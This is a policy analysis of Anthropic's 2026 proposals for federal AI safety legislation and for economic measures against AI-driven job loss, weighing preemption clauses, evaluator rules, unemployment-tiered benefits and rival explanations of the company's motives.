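| Proposal | Main safety provisions | State laws it would override | Main problem under the June clause |
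|---|---|---|---|
| House draft, June 2026 | Disclosure; audits twice a year | Laws targeting the development of AI models, for three years | Preemption reaches beyond catastrophic risk |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Outside evaluators who must meet set standards | Laws on frontier AI, such as SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 | Weaker than the framework on security and automated research |
| Senate negotiations, September 2026 | Duty of care; power to block models | State AI laws, to an unknown extent | No published text |
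| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Outside evaluators; power to block models through a court | Laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting | Evaluator rules and blocking power weaker than the framework's strongest measures |

### Anthropic's draft bill against its own clause

Anthropic's draft closely followed parts of the clause. It left state laws on child safety, civil rights and whistleblowers in place, preserved liability under state common law, and resolved ambiguities in the states' favor.

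The draft did much worse on the minimum. In June, Anthropic had described a power to act when an assessment found a "significant risk" of catastrophe. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable, imminent and large enough to meet SB 53's threshold for deaths, injuries or damage. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the court would give no deference to the department or to the independent evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm an order might do to the developer, its users and the public, but the draft did not require it to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

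The rules for evaluators were weaker too. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them. Bullock predicted that they would compete to offer developers the least troublesome audit at the lowest price. The June framework had warned about this and recommended that governments publish standards and explore licensing.

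Preemption made this gap worse. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists outside evaluation among the subjects on which the draft would override state law. Before the first audits took place, Illinois could have lost the audit rules that Anthropic had supported a few months earlier, with no comparable federal standards to replace them. The draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode argued that this would probably make a court order against a dangerous model harder to obtain than under existing law.

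The draft was better than the FRONTIER Act in some respects. Hashim credits it with good provisions on companies' security and with addressing automated research and models that escape containment. But neither bill was strong enough to meet the standard for preempting state law that Anthropic had published in June.

Cimino replied publicly within days, in a statement quoted at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He described the text as a translation of the framework for a few congressional offices, and said it did not include everything Anthropic wanted. He promised to revise the preemption section so that states would keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down its models. He also wrote that some members of Congress would be reluctant to pass any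 law that did not limit regulation at the state or federal level. That may be true, but it is a reason to offer preemption as a concession late in a negotiation rather than to include it in the first draft, as Anthropic did.

Cimino defended preemption as a common feature of American law and gave two examples, nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices. The two fields differ on liability. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court let a jury award punitive damages under state law against the operator of a plutonium plant, although nuclear safety was a federal responsibility. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court barred state claims over the safety of a heart catheter that federal regulators had approved. Anthropic's fourth condition follows the nuclear example, so a federal law that copied the medical device rules would not meet it.

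Amodei took a position more favorable to the states at the end of November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five elements for a federal law: risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to control the overall pace of development. In the passage on preemption, quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wrote that any federal bill should be "primarily" a floor and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also repeated that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability.

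Under the June clause, a strong enough federal law could have prevented Illinois from requiring stricter audits, but Illinois could probably require them under the November position. Parekh (2026) noted in *AI* that Amodei published the essay a few weeks after the midterm elections, in which Democrats won control of both houses of Congress starting in January 2027. Their victory may make it easier for Congress to pass a federal floor, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

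## Workers and the economy: from collecting data to proposing policy

Before June 2026, Anthropic's advice to governments about AI and jobs was mainly to collect better data. Amodei later listed this among early measures that were "not enough" but had felt like all that was possible. The Economic Policy Framework proposes savings accounts, wage subsidies and longer unemployment benefits. But Anthropic tied the larger measures to the unemployment rate, which can stay low while young people struggle to find a first job.

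### What the Economic Index measures

Anthropic launched its Economic Index in February 2025 to track what work people do with Claude. The company matches a sample of anonymized conversations to O*NET, a US database of the tasks that make up about 800 occupations. If a user asks Claude to find the error in a program, the conversation counts toward one of a programmer's tasks. The index also separates automation, in which the user hands over a whole task, from augmentation, in which the user and Claude work on it together.

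The fourth edition drew on 2 million conversations and found that AI was mostly helping people do their jobs, according to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026). The index can't show what happens to those people afterwards. An employer might use the time Claude saves to produce more or to dismiss someone, and the conversation would look the same. The index also covers only one company's models. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had been unable to see Claude's effects outside user sessions and added a survey asking users how AI was changing their work and opportunities.

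### A warning, a research program and nine ideas

In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. Semafor's *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI's economic impact* reported in June that the prediction had upset the Trump administration and that Anthropic had launched the Economic Futures Program. Through the program, Anthropic offered researchers grants and free use of its models, set up forums for policy proposals, and promised to expand the index. That autumn it committed $10 million to the program.

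The forums produced much of the material for Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), published in October. The post describes nine ideas, most of them from outside economists and policy experts, and sorts them by how badly AI might disrupt the economy. Anthropic wrote that the ideas did not necessarily represent its own positions and that none was a definitive recommendation.

The exception was faster permits for data centers, power plants and transmission lines, which Anthropic said it had consistently advocated. It also thought taxes on computing power or AI output deserved "serious study", even though they would reduce its revenue and profits.

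### The March 2026 study of jobs

In March 2026, two of the company's economists, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, tried to connect the use of Claude to what was happening in the labor market. Their study for Anthropic introduced a measure called observed exposure, which they calculated as follows:

1. They started with an earlier academic estimate of which tasks a language model could make at least twice as fast.
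2. They counted a task as covered only if people were using Claude for it often enough at work.
3. They gave full weight to automated use and half weight to use that assisted a person.
4. They averaged the results for each occupation, according to how much time workers spend on each task.

A job's exposure is the share of working time spent on tasks that Claude automates, with tasks it only helps with counted at half weight. If a clerk spends half her time entering data, a quarter drafting letters and a quarter greeting visitors, and Claude fully automates the data entry and helps with the letters, her job's exposure is about 62%. Computer programmers had the highest exposure, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives. About 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, had none. Actual use was far below what was possible. A language model could in theory speed up 94% of tasks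 in computing and mathematics, but Claude covered only 33%.

Massenkoff and McCrory then used a monthly government survey to compare unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers and those with no exposure. The gap had barely changed since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and the change was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The method could detect a change of roughly one percentage point, so it might have missed a smaller one.

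Young workers were the possible exception. Among people aged 22 to 25, the rate of starting new jobs in highly exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022, while older workers showed no such drop. This result was barely statistically significant, and the young people who did not start these jobs might have stayed in their existing jobs, taken different ones or gone back to school.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, had found a similar pattern in payroll records from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. After controlling for problems affecting whole companies, they found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones. Employment of experienced workers remained stable. Anthropic cited both studies at the start of the Economic Policy Framework.

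### The foundations and the three tiers

Under the framework, the government would first put in place three things it would need in any scenario. Anthropic recommended more money for statistical agencies and a requirement that AI developers and other firms report how they use AI and how this affects their workers. A small government unit would track AI across the economy, sector by sector, and warn when a policy response was needed. States would also modernize the computer systems that pay unemployment insurance. During the pandemic, many of these systems could not handle the number of claims, took months to deliver emergency benefits and made billions of dollars in improper payments.

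The rest of the framework depends on how bad things get:

- **Tier 1, about 5% unemployment.** The economy looks normal, but workers have to change jobs and skills faster. The main proposal is to give everyone a capital account, a personal investment fund that the government helps to start. Anthropic also proposed wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for retaining workers, easier entry into licensed occupations, and better systems for matching people to jobs.
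- **Tier 2, about 10% unemployment.** Unemployment insurance would last longer. Industries losing many jobs to AI would get special help, and people who had exhausted their benefits would receive monthly payments for basic needs. Government could also regulate how fast companies displace workers.
- **Tier 3, unemployment above historical peaks.** The government would replace the income of a large share of the workforce for years, and pay for more jobs in fields such as care and teaching. It would need new taxes and new ways of distributing money.

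The boundary of Tier 3 is unclear. As Gizmodo pointed out, US unemployment reached 25% in 1933. If Anthropic meant that peak, a country with 20% unemployment would still be in Tier 2. If it meant the highest rate since the Second World War, which was just under 15% in April 2020, Tier 3 would begin at a much lower rate.

### One worker in each tier

Take a customer service representative who earns $48,000 a year and loses her job because her employer has automated most of its calls.

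In Tier 1, a tax credit might persuade her employer to move her into a substantially different role. If the employer dismisses her anyway, she gets ordinary unemployment benefits and perhaps a place on a training course connected to a local employer. If she then takes a job at $36,000, wage insurance would cover part of the $12,000 difference for a limited time. Anthropic did not specify how much, but at half she would receive $6,000 a year. She could also draw on her capital account, but it might not hold much, since a $1,000 deposit growing by 7% a year is worth only about $1,400 after five years. Anthropic acknowledged that the accounts would not cushion job losses in the near term.

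In Tier 2, new jobs are harder to find. Her unemployment benefits continue automatically past the usual limit, whichever state she lives in. She may get help with moving to another city. When the benefits end, she receives monthly payments for food, housing and healthcare, which are higher if she agrees to work in a field with a labor shortage, such as elder care. A rule on the pace of displacement might also have made her employer automate its calls more slowly.

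In Tier 3, her benefits last as long as the labor market stays bad, but they gradually stop reflecting her old salary, so she and her former manager would end up with similar payments. Anthropic reasoned that paying people in proportion to their former wages becomes harder to justify when they have been out of work for years. It also thought that a common minimum could lead naturally to something like a basic income.

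### What Anthropic recommended and what it only mentioned

Anthropic supported some of these measures much more firmly than others. It clearly recommended the foundations and the Tier 1 measures, including capital accounts and wage insurance. It called expanded unemployment insurance its priority at 10% unemployment, but in the framework it wrote only that "we should consider" making the extension automatic.

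Anthropic was more tentative about the pace of displacement. If disruption reached Tier 2 levels, it "would support" regulations and incentives to slow displacement, as long as they applied to every firm. It argued that a company that slowed down alone would lose its market to others. But it did not say whether such a rule would limit layoffs, require notice, tax automation or do something else, and it did not include the rule in its list of Tier 2 measures.

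For Tier 3, Anthropic wrote that it was "not yet ready to advocate specific policies". It named basic income, public wealth funds, a higher capital gains tax and levies on AI use as candidates for research. Amodei's essay is somewhat bolder, which makes Anthropic's position easy to misread. He wrote that long-term income support would probably become necessary if AI permanently reduced the demand for labor, and gave basic income as one possible mechanism. Fortune (2026) overstated this when it reported that he was calling for universal basic income.

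The nine ideas from October 2025 fared differently in June:

| Idea in October 2025 | Scenario in October | Position in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training grants, at a suggested $10,000 a year per trainee | Nearly all | Recommended in Tier 1, without an amount |
| Tax breaks for training and retaining workers | Nearly all | Recommended in Tier 1 as credits for firms that move workers into different roles |
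| Closing corporate tax loopholes | Nearly all | Not mentioned |
| Faster permits for AI infrastructure | Nearly all | Not mentioned |
| Help for displaced workers modeled on aid for those who lose jobs to trade, at first about $700 million a year | Moderate | Proposed in Tier 2 as support for particular sectors, without a budget |
| Taxes on computing power or AI output | Moderate | Named in Tier 3 only |
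| Public wealth funds with stakes in AI | Fast-moving | Named in Tier 3 only |
| Value-added tax | Fast-moving | Named in Tier 3 as a broad consumption tax |
| Low-rate tax on business wealth | Fast-moving | Not mentioned |

Anthropic turned three of the nine ideas into proposals. It also added several proposals that were not in the October post, including capital accounts, wage insurance, longer unemployment benefits and rules on the pace of displacement.

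AI taxes moved in the other direction. In October, Anthropic placed them in the moderate scenario, where AI had already caused measurable wage declines and job losses. One reason was that the taxes could fund help for workers. In June, Anthropic moved them to the most extreme tier without explaining why. Under that plan, the company would pay no special tax at 10% unemployment, though a legislature could still adopt one. One argument for the change is that taxing AI output could discourage useful applications before the government needs the money. But the Tier 2 measures would be expensive, and the framework does not say how to fund them.

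### How well the evidence supports the measures

Anthropic cited research for most of its proposals and was fairly candid about the weak results. The evidence is best for extending unemployment benefits. In the studies it cited from the Great Recession and the pandemic, longer benefits did little to discourage people from looking for work and helped families keep up essential spending. Other research found that spending drops sharply when benefits run out. But employers resumed hiring after both crises. If AI permanently reduces the demand for labor, longer benefits will still help families pay their bills, but may no longer support workers until they find a new job.

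An automatic extension also has to be passed before it is needed. Anthropic placed the reform in Tier 2, but advised governments to design such responses in advance. If Congress waited for 10% unemployment before passing the extension, it would come as late as the emergency laws it was meant to replace.

The cited studies of wage insurance had mixed results. A US study found that the insurance got people back to work and paid for itself, because the government saved on unemployment benefits and collected more income tax. Studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

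The customer service representative's case shows why the results might differ. If each extra week of work saves the government $400 in benefits and brings in $100 in tax, her $6,000 subsidy pays for itself in a year only if it gets her back to work at least 12 weeks sooner. If she would have taken the same job anyway, the government pays $6,000 and saves nothing. The US study examined a program for older workers who had lost their jobs to foreign trade, so its results may not apply to a 25-year-old programmer.

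In its broader plan, Anthropic warned that some measures suited to a temporary shock could do harm in a lasting one, by tying income more closely to employment just when society needs to loosen that tie. Wage insurance seems a clear example, since it pays only people who have found work, yet Anthropic would make it larger and longer-lasting in Tier 3.

Retraining has also had mixed results. Traditional government programs have a patchy record, while shorter courses connected to particular employers and industries have raised incomes significantly. Those courses usually screen their applicants and teach skills that local employers already want. They may work less well for hundreds of thousands of people at once, especially if AI is reducing demand for workers in many occupations. Anthropic reported only modest benefits from career counseling, help with job searches and automated job recommendations.

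Tax credits for retaining workers can preserve jobs in a crisis, but they can also prop up unproductive companies and attract fraud, as Anthropic noted. They would also be hard to police. An employer could retitle a job and claim the role was substantially different, or collect the credit for a transfer it had already planned.

The case for easier licensing is stronger. About 24% of US workers hold a license or certification, and the research Anthropic cited found that licensing rules reduce employment and raise prices without a corresponding benefit. That is a good reason to reform licensing whether or not AI displaces anyone.

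### The unemployment rate as a trigger

Anthropic chose the unemployment rate because it is familiar, regularly measured and a direct sign of economic harm. In the March study, Massenkoff and McCrory gave a similar reason for using it. A fall in job postings may not hurt anyone if similar jobs open elsewhere, whereas an unemployed person wants work and hasn't found it.

But the unemployment rate counts people without jobs only if they are looking for work. In a hypothetical economy, 43 of the 1,020 people in the labor force are unemployed, a rate of 4.2%. Employers then stop hiring for 20 junior jobs. If the 20 young people who would have filled them keep looking, the rate rises to 6.2%. If they go to graduate school instead, the labor force shrinks to 1,000 and the rate rises only to 4.3%, even though the same number of jobs has disappeared.

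The rate can also hide serious damage to one part of the workforce. The March study describes a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", in which unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers doubles from 3% to 6%. This would raise the national rate by only about three quarters of a point. In June 2026, the national rate would have risen from 4.2% to about 5%, a level Anthropic's framework treats as the baseline economy.

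AI might also affect pay more than employment. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), written for the investment firm Apollo, used Anthropic's index to compare 321 occupations. After 2023, the most exposed occupations had a 6.7% decline in real wage growth, with no detectable effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead found that companies adjusted mainly through employment and little through pay. Averages for whole occupations may hide what happens to their youngest workers, which could explain part of the difference. The conflict over wages remains, but under either finding much of the harm could occur without a large rise in unemployment.

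Anthropic recognized the problem in general terms and advised governments to also watch labor force participation, underemployment, wages and labor's share of national income. But it gave no threshold for any of them, so a government following the framework would not know how far wages had to fall before it should act.

The problem is worse because Anthropic placed its help for new workers in Tier 2. A graduate who has never had a job generally can't claim unemployment insurance and has no former wage to insure. Under Tier 2, people who have searched for some time without finding a first job could get the monthly payments for basic needs. When Anthropic published the framework, the evidence already suggested that fewer young people were getting jobs in exposed occupations, but unemployment was less than half the Tier 2 level.

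In Tier 1, the same graduate might get a training grant or a capital account. Credits for retaining existing staff would not help her, and could hurt her if they encouraged companies to fill vacancies from within. In Tier 2, a limit on layoffs could also hurt her, since employers may hire fewer people if they expect layoffs to be difficult.

A better trigger for this group would be the share of recent graduates in work, or the rate at which young people start jobs in the most exposed occupations. Both would give more false alarms, because the samples are smaller and young people change jobs and return to school for many reasons. The March finding was barely statistically significant. But payments to a limited group of first-time job seekers would cost relatively little, so a false alarm would matter less than it would for a general extension of unemployment benefits.

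### The money Anthropic promised

Anthropic announced $350 million in spending with the framework. It committed $200 million, 20 times its commitment of the previous autumn, to an Economic Futures Research Fund, which would pay for large trials of promising policies and evaluations of existing programs. The other $150 million was for a national fellowship for people early in their careers, who would help spread the benefits of AI to communities across the country. ABC News' *Anthropic pledges $200M to research AI's economic impact* (2026), a report by the Associated Press, found few details about the fund.

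Funding research makes sense because the effects of so many of the plan's measures are uncertain. A trial that offered wage insurance to some displaced office workers and not to others could help settle the disagreement among existing studies. The fellowship is the only part aimed specifically at people starting their careers, but it is small. If each place cost $75,000, it would fund 2,000 places.

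Neither sum would cover much of the benefits themselves. At 10% unemployment, about 17 million Americans would be out of work. Paying half of them $400 a week would cost $3.4 billion a week, so $350 million would last less than a day. Anthropic said it was willing to help fund the responses it recommended and to pay its "fair share", but did not say how much that was. In October 2026 it also pledged 5% of its shares to the "public good", again without details, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026).

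### Responses from policy experts and unions

Brookings, a think tank, called Anthropic the first leading AI developer to publish an economic policy framework. It also noted that elected officials, candidates and scholars were already promoting many of the same tools, such as more generous unemployment insurance and public wealth funds. The framework's main contribution was therefore to arrange these tools by severity and show which ones a large AI company would support.

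Anthropic was arguably more cautious about public ownership than its main rival. OpenAI's Sam Altman had recently met Senator Bernie Sanders to discuss a public wealth fund holding shares in AI companies, and Trump told reporters on 10 June that he would meet AI executives about "giving back" to the public. Anthropic left wealth funds for Tier 3, but in Tier 1 it proposed letting capital accounts hold shares in AI companies. Existing accounts could not do this because they were limited to index funds. The change would give people a direct stake earlier, but make their savings depend more on the success of a few companies.

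Equitable Growth, another think tank, argued in *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* that uncertainty about the pace of job losses was no excuse for failing to help workers now. Anthropic's first tier follows the same reasoning, but its support for first-time job seekers does not, because that support would begin only when unemployment reached 10%.

Anthropic promised to engage unions directly and said its proposals would be stronger if workers helped to shape them. The framework gives unions no role, although they could negotiate over some of the steps that Anthropic urged on employers, such as deciding in advance how to use the time AI saves. Unions have also questioned whether employers are honest about why they cut jobs. When Barclays announced that it would cut about 5,000 jobs and cited gains from AI, the union Unite accused the bank of using AI as an excuse,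 according to Bot Mutiny. If a benefit were reserved for people displaced by AI, someone would have to decide which explanation was true. Wage insurance and unemployment benefits can avoid that decision by covering every displaced worker.

### Anthropic's later research

In July 2026, six weeks after the framework appeared, McCrory reviewed 18 months of Anthropic's economic research and concluded that AI had not yet had a significant effect on the US labor market. Fortune contrasted this with Amodei's warnings, which had varied. In May 2026 he suggested that when AI takes over 90% of a job, the remaining 10% can expand to fill a person's time and greatly raise productivity. In June he wrote that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property" of the technology. McCrory's finding means that the case for Tiers 2 and 3 still relied on predictions. It does not refute the May 2025 forecast,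 which covers the years to 2030.

In September, Anthropic's economists modeled some of those predictions in *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, which lets users enter their own expectations about AI and see what the US economy might look like in 2030. In the model, unemployment stays within its historical range even if AI raises growth to about twice the normal rate. Knowledge workers' job prospects and wages suffer only in scenarios where growth is faster than any in economic history.

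This gives some support to Anthropic's decision to reserve its most drastic measures for an extreme case. But the model calculates output from what the economy can produce and leaves out whether people who have lost their incomes can still buy it. As another Fortune article explained, mass unemployment would normally reduce spending and cause further damage. Limiting that damage is one of the main purposes of Tier 2, but the model also omits policy responses, so it cannot show whether longer benefits would help.

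The most relevant later evidence comes from *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study of the company's own workforce. It combined employment records, data on AI use, staff surveys and hiring decisions with 17 interviews, according to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site. By August 2026, AI agents directed by employees were working six hours for every hour worked by a person. Engineers were submitting code changes five times as often as six months earlier, though Wilmers and colleagues cautioned that more code was not necessarily better.

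Between early 2025 and mid-2026, junior employees' share of new technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, and their share of all technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) includes these figures and quotes the study at length. The company tripled in size in a year and was still hiring more technical staff overall, so the shares alone do not show how many fewer juniors it hired. Total technical hiring would have had to triple for the number of junior hires to stay the same. In an April survey, about a third of the managers of machine-learning teams and a fifth of software managers said they were hiring less because of AI.

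Outside researchers were skeptical. Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, noted that no independent auditor had assessed the study, which came out as the company was preparing to go public. Morgan Frank of Case Western Reserve University had found that the job market for AI-exposed work was deteriorating before ChatGPT appeared. He pointed to other possible causes of recent job losses, such as companies cutting staff hired during the pandemic. His objection is important for the national figures but less persuasive for Anthropic, which was growing fast and whose managers gave AI as a reason.

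The software engineer Lorin Hochstein raised a longer-term problem in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026). According to Hochstein, managers at Anthropic now looked for judgment and the ability to work independently, which they did not yet trust AI agents to provide. But engineers acquire these qualities through years of junior work, so if the whole industry stopped hiring beginners, it would eventually run out of experienced people. Because each company saves money by leaving the training to others, there is a reasonable case for public subsidies to employers that take on beginners. The trainee grants in the October 2025 post would have worked this way, with annual payments to employers that created formal trainee positions.

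Anthropic's own practice also fit poorly with its advice to other employers. In June the company urged them to redesign early-career roles around AI, but two months earlier its engineering and research teams had begun giving less priority to junior hiring. By October it had set up an early-warning system for jobs at risk and was moving affected employees into other roles. Wilmers and colleagues wrote that none of Anthropic's measures directly addressed the slowdown in junior hiring, since protecting current employees does nothing for "those not hired to begin with".

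## Why the position changed: competing explanations

Anthropic's hiring did not match its advice to other employers, and critics suspect that its stated reasons for wanting regulation also differ from its real ones. Anthropic says it asked for more regulation in June 2026 because the dangers had become clear enough to regulate. Its critics say it wants rules that help its business. A third explanation, which Amodei partly concedes, is that the company asks for what lawmakers will accept. Safety advocates add that it still asks for less than the dangers it describes would justify. All four could be partly true. The best evidence comes from cases where they predict different actions by Anthropic.

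### Anthropic's explanation: the risks became definite

Amodei gave Anthropic's explanation in his June 2026 essay. He argued that rules written before people understand a danger tend to miss it, so the company supported disclosure until it knew what to regulate. By June, he wrote, the evidence had become "undeniable" and the risks were "clearly here".

Anthropic had predicted such a change. Amodei wrote in August 2024 that prescriptive rules might make sense in two to three years, and the company called its 2025 transparency framework an interim step. In January 2026, three months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Amodei thought it might soon be time for a law on biological weapons. So the company did not invent this reason after the fact, although the 2024 forecast depended on industry practices maturing, which still had not happened in 2026.

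The earlier history is harder to explain this way:

| Date | Evidence of danger | Politics | Anthropic's main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Models could fill in some steps toward a biological weapon, unreliably | Senators were discussing licenses for AI developers | Models must pass safety tests before release |
| July 2024 | Models were improving, but gave weapon makers little extra help | California's legislature was close to passing SB 1047 | Published safety frameworks, and liability after harm |
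| July 2025 | Models might double or triple a person's chance of success in some weapons-related areas | The Senate had just rejected a ten-year ban on state AI laws | Disclosure |
| June 2026 | Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws | The White House had ordered voluntary testing, and a House draft included audits | Outside evaluation, and options for blocking models |

Anthropic's policy requests became weaker between 2023 and 2025, even though the evidence had improved. If uncertainty was the reason to ask only for disclosure, its requests should have been weakest in 2023, when the company was most uncertain.

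Anthropic's experience with its Responsible Scaling Policy is a partial explanation. Amodei complained that the policy had wasted effort on requirements that turned out not to matter. The company adopted it two months after his Senate testimony, so by 2024 it had learned something about how safety rules fail, even if it had learned less about the risks. That experience could explain why it stopped asking for strict tests, and it fits the 2026 proposal, which relies on evaluators to judge the remaining risk instead of listing precautions.

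Uncertainty about which risks will matter most does not explain why Anthropic dropped outside verification in July 2025, nine months after asking for it, because an outsider can check whether a company is following its own safety framework without knowing which risks those are.

The Economic Policy Framework also fits the explanation poorly. In June 2026 there was little sign that AI had affected national employment, yet Anthropic moved from a list of ideas to proposals. Amodei's reason was that governments and companies needed time to adapt. That is sensible, and the larger measures would still take effect only after unemployment rose. But he applied a different rule to safety legislation, where he thought acting before there was evidence was likely to produce bad law.

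### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, accused Anthropic of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that was hurting start-ups. Amodei replied that SB 53 spared smaller companies and that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers.

Critics repeated the charge after the June documents. James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat, told the New York Post that a company benefits from regulation "because it hinders your competitors" (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*). Two scholars made the fullest version of the argument in Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). They argued that compulsory testing would cost Anthropic little because it had already paid for adversarial testing and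 compliance reviews. They also argued that small start-ups, universities and open-source developers would face heavy new costs, leaving Anthropic with less competition.

This is mostly wrong about start-ups and universities, because the financial thresholds in Anthropic's framework would exempt nearly all of them. A university laboratory would have no new duties, and a small company might gain an advantage over larger ones.

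The charge is more persuasive for companies just above the threshold. Suppose the duties cost each developer $50 million a year. A company with $500 million in AI revenue would spend 10% of it on compliance. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, $50 million would be less than 0.1% of its annual revenue.

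Large developers that publish their models' weights face a greater risk. If an agency barred further releases until a developer corrected a violation, Anthropic could add safeguards to the model on its own servers and resume releases, but a developer that had already published a dangerous model might never be able to comply. Anthropic mostly sells access to closed models, so it would benefit from this difference. But the difference comes from a real danger, which Amodei had described to the Senate in 2023, so a disinterested legislator might propose the same rule.

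### What the rules would cost Anthropic

If Anthropic wanted only to burden its rivals, it would have proposed duties it already met. It already met many of the June duties, since it published safety frameworks, system cards and risk reports. The main exception is regular outside review, which it had promised only under narrow conditions. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter rate for a year, a fine of 1% of annual revenue would be about $670 million.

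A law based on the framework would also take away some of Anthropic's freedom to change its safety policy, whose changelog lists five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Anthropic could still revise its methods but could not drop the risk reports or outside reviews. A power to block dangerous models would first affect the developers with the most capable models, and Anthropic was usually among them.

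Anthropic acknowledged these costs in the documents for its planned public share sale. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes the company telling investors that the regulation it supports "would apply to us" and could slow its growth. The costs are real, but the passage is weak evidence of Anthropic's motives because companies list almost every imaginable risk in such filings, partly because investors can sue over omissions.

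Another passage Lansing quotes suggests a more modest commercial motive. Anthropic complained that regulators had used its disclosures to justify scrutinizing it more closely than less transparent competitors. A company in that position gains from a law that makes its competitors publish too. This motive is self-interested but compatible with the public interest, because without such a law the most candid developer is at a disadvantage. It may be the best commercial explanation for the 2025 transparency framework.

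In *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, Saanya Ojha defends Amodei's sincerity on different grounds, arguing that he has been consistent because he asked for regulation when OpenAI was clearly ahead and kept asking as Anthropic caught up. Regulatory capture is indeed a poor explanation for Anthropic's strictest request, which it made in 2023, when it had a much smaller business to protect. But Amodei was less consistent than Ojha suggests. Anthropic asked for less as it grew in 2024 and 2025, and asked for more again only when it was among the leaders.

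### The share sale

On 1 June, nine days before it published the frameworks, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration for the share sale. The Fudan scholars connected the sale to Amodei's warnings, which in their view displayed the company's skill at managing danger and turned its reputation for safety into an asset that investors could price. According to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), critics had long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerous. Amodei rejected the idea that AI needed better marketing, writing that people worry about AI because they "correctly perceive that its risks are real".

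The dates do little to show which explanation is right. In May, Anthropic set itself a deadline of 1 July for its policy proposals, but it must already have been preparing the share sale.

The company's statements to investors are more useful. Anthropic (2026) made its IPO registration public on 26 October. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, the section on risks runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, and includes the chance that Anthropic's own technology could endanger humanity. Even so, Mowshowitz thought the company had played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal business. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the company had written little about the risks to people other than investors.

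Anthropic's IPO filing listed its demands for regulation as a risk, though the company would have had reason to present them as a strength if it had expected them to attract investors. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company foresaw possible investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and visa decisions, and still expected to continue its advocacy. A reputation for safety may help Anthropic win customers and recruit staff, but the filing gives little support to the idea that the June proposals were mainly for shareholders.

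Anthropic's legal form is weaker evidence of good intentions than it may appear. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that experts told the Associated Press the company had wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, requires such companies to report on their public benefit at least every two years, but only to their stockholders.

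The founders' promise to donate 80% of their wealth is more substantial, because it reduces what they personally gain from favorable rules. But they would still keep large fortunes, and the value of their donations also depends on the share price.

### What lawmakers would accept

Amodei's essay supports the political explanation more openly than company statements usually do. He wrote that it had been hard to persuade most policymakers to do anything about AI, and that transparency laws, export controls and data collection had "felt like all that was possible". In June he found policymakers "unusually open" to action, partly because of a public backlash against unregulated AI.

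Asking for what a legislature might pass is not dishonest, but this account is in tension with the essay's other explanation, that transparency was "the right approach at that time". If Anthropic thought stricter rules were right but unattainable in 2025, then politics limited its requests at least as much as the evidence did. That seems to describe 2025, when the company had evidence that its models might help with biological weapons, but Congress was considering whether to stop states from regulating AI at all.

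By June 2026 there was much more to negotiate over. On 2 June, Trump signed his order on voluntary testing and OpenAI published a proposal. The House draft, with its twice-yearly audits, followed two days later. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says OpenAI's proposal relied on an outside evaluator that could not block a release, and calls Anthropic's approach sharply different. Political opportunity can explain why Anthropic published in June, but not why it went further than OpenAI, its main competitor, on the power to block releases.

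Public opinion may explain the Economic Policy Framework better than the employment figures do. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025. Losing jobs to AI was the most common fear in every state, and 64% of respondents shared it. Anthropic published these results two days after the framework but had finished the survey about six months earlier.

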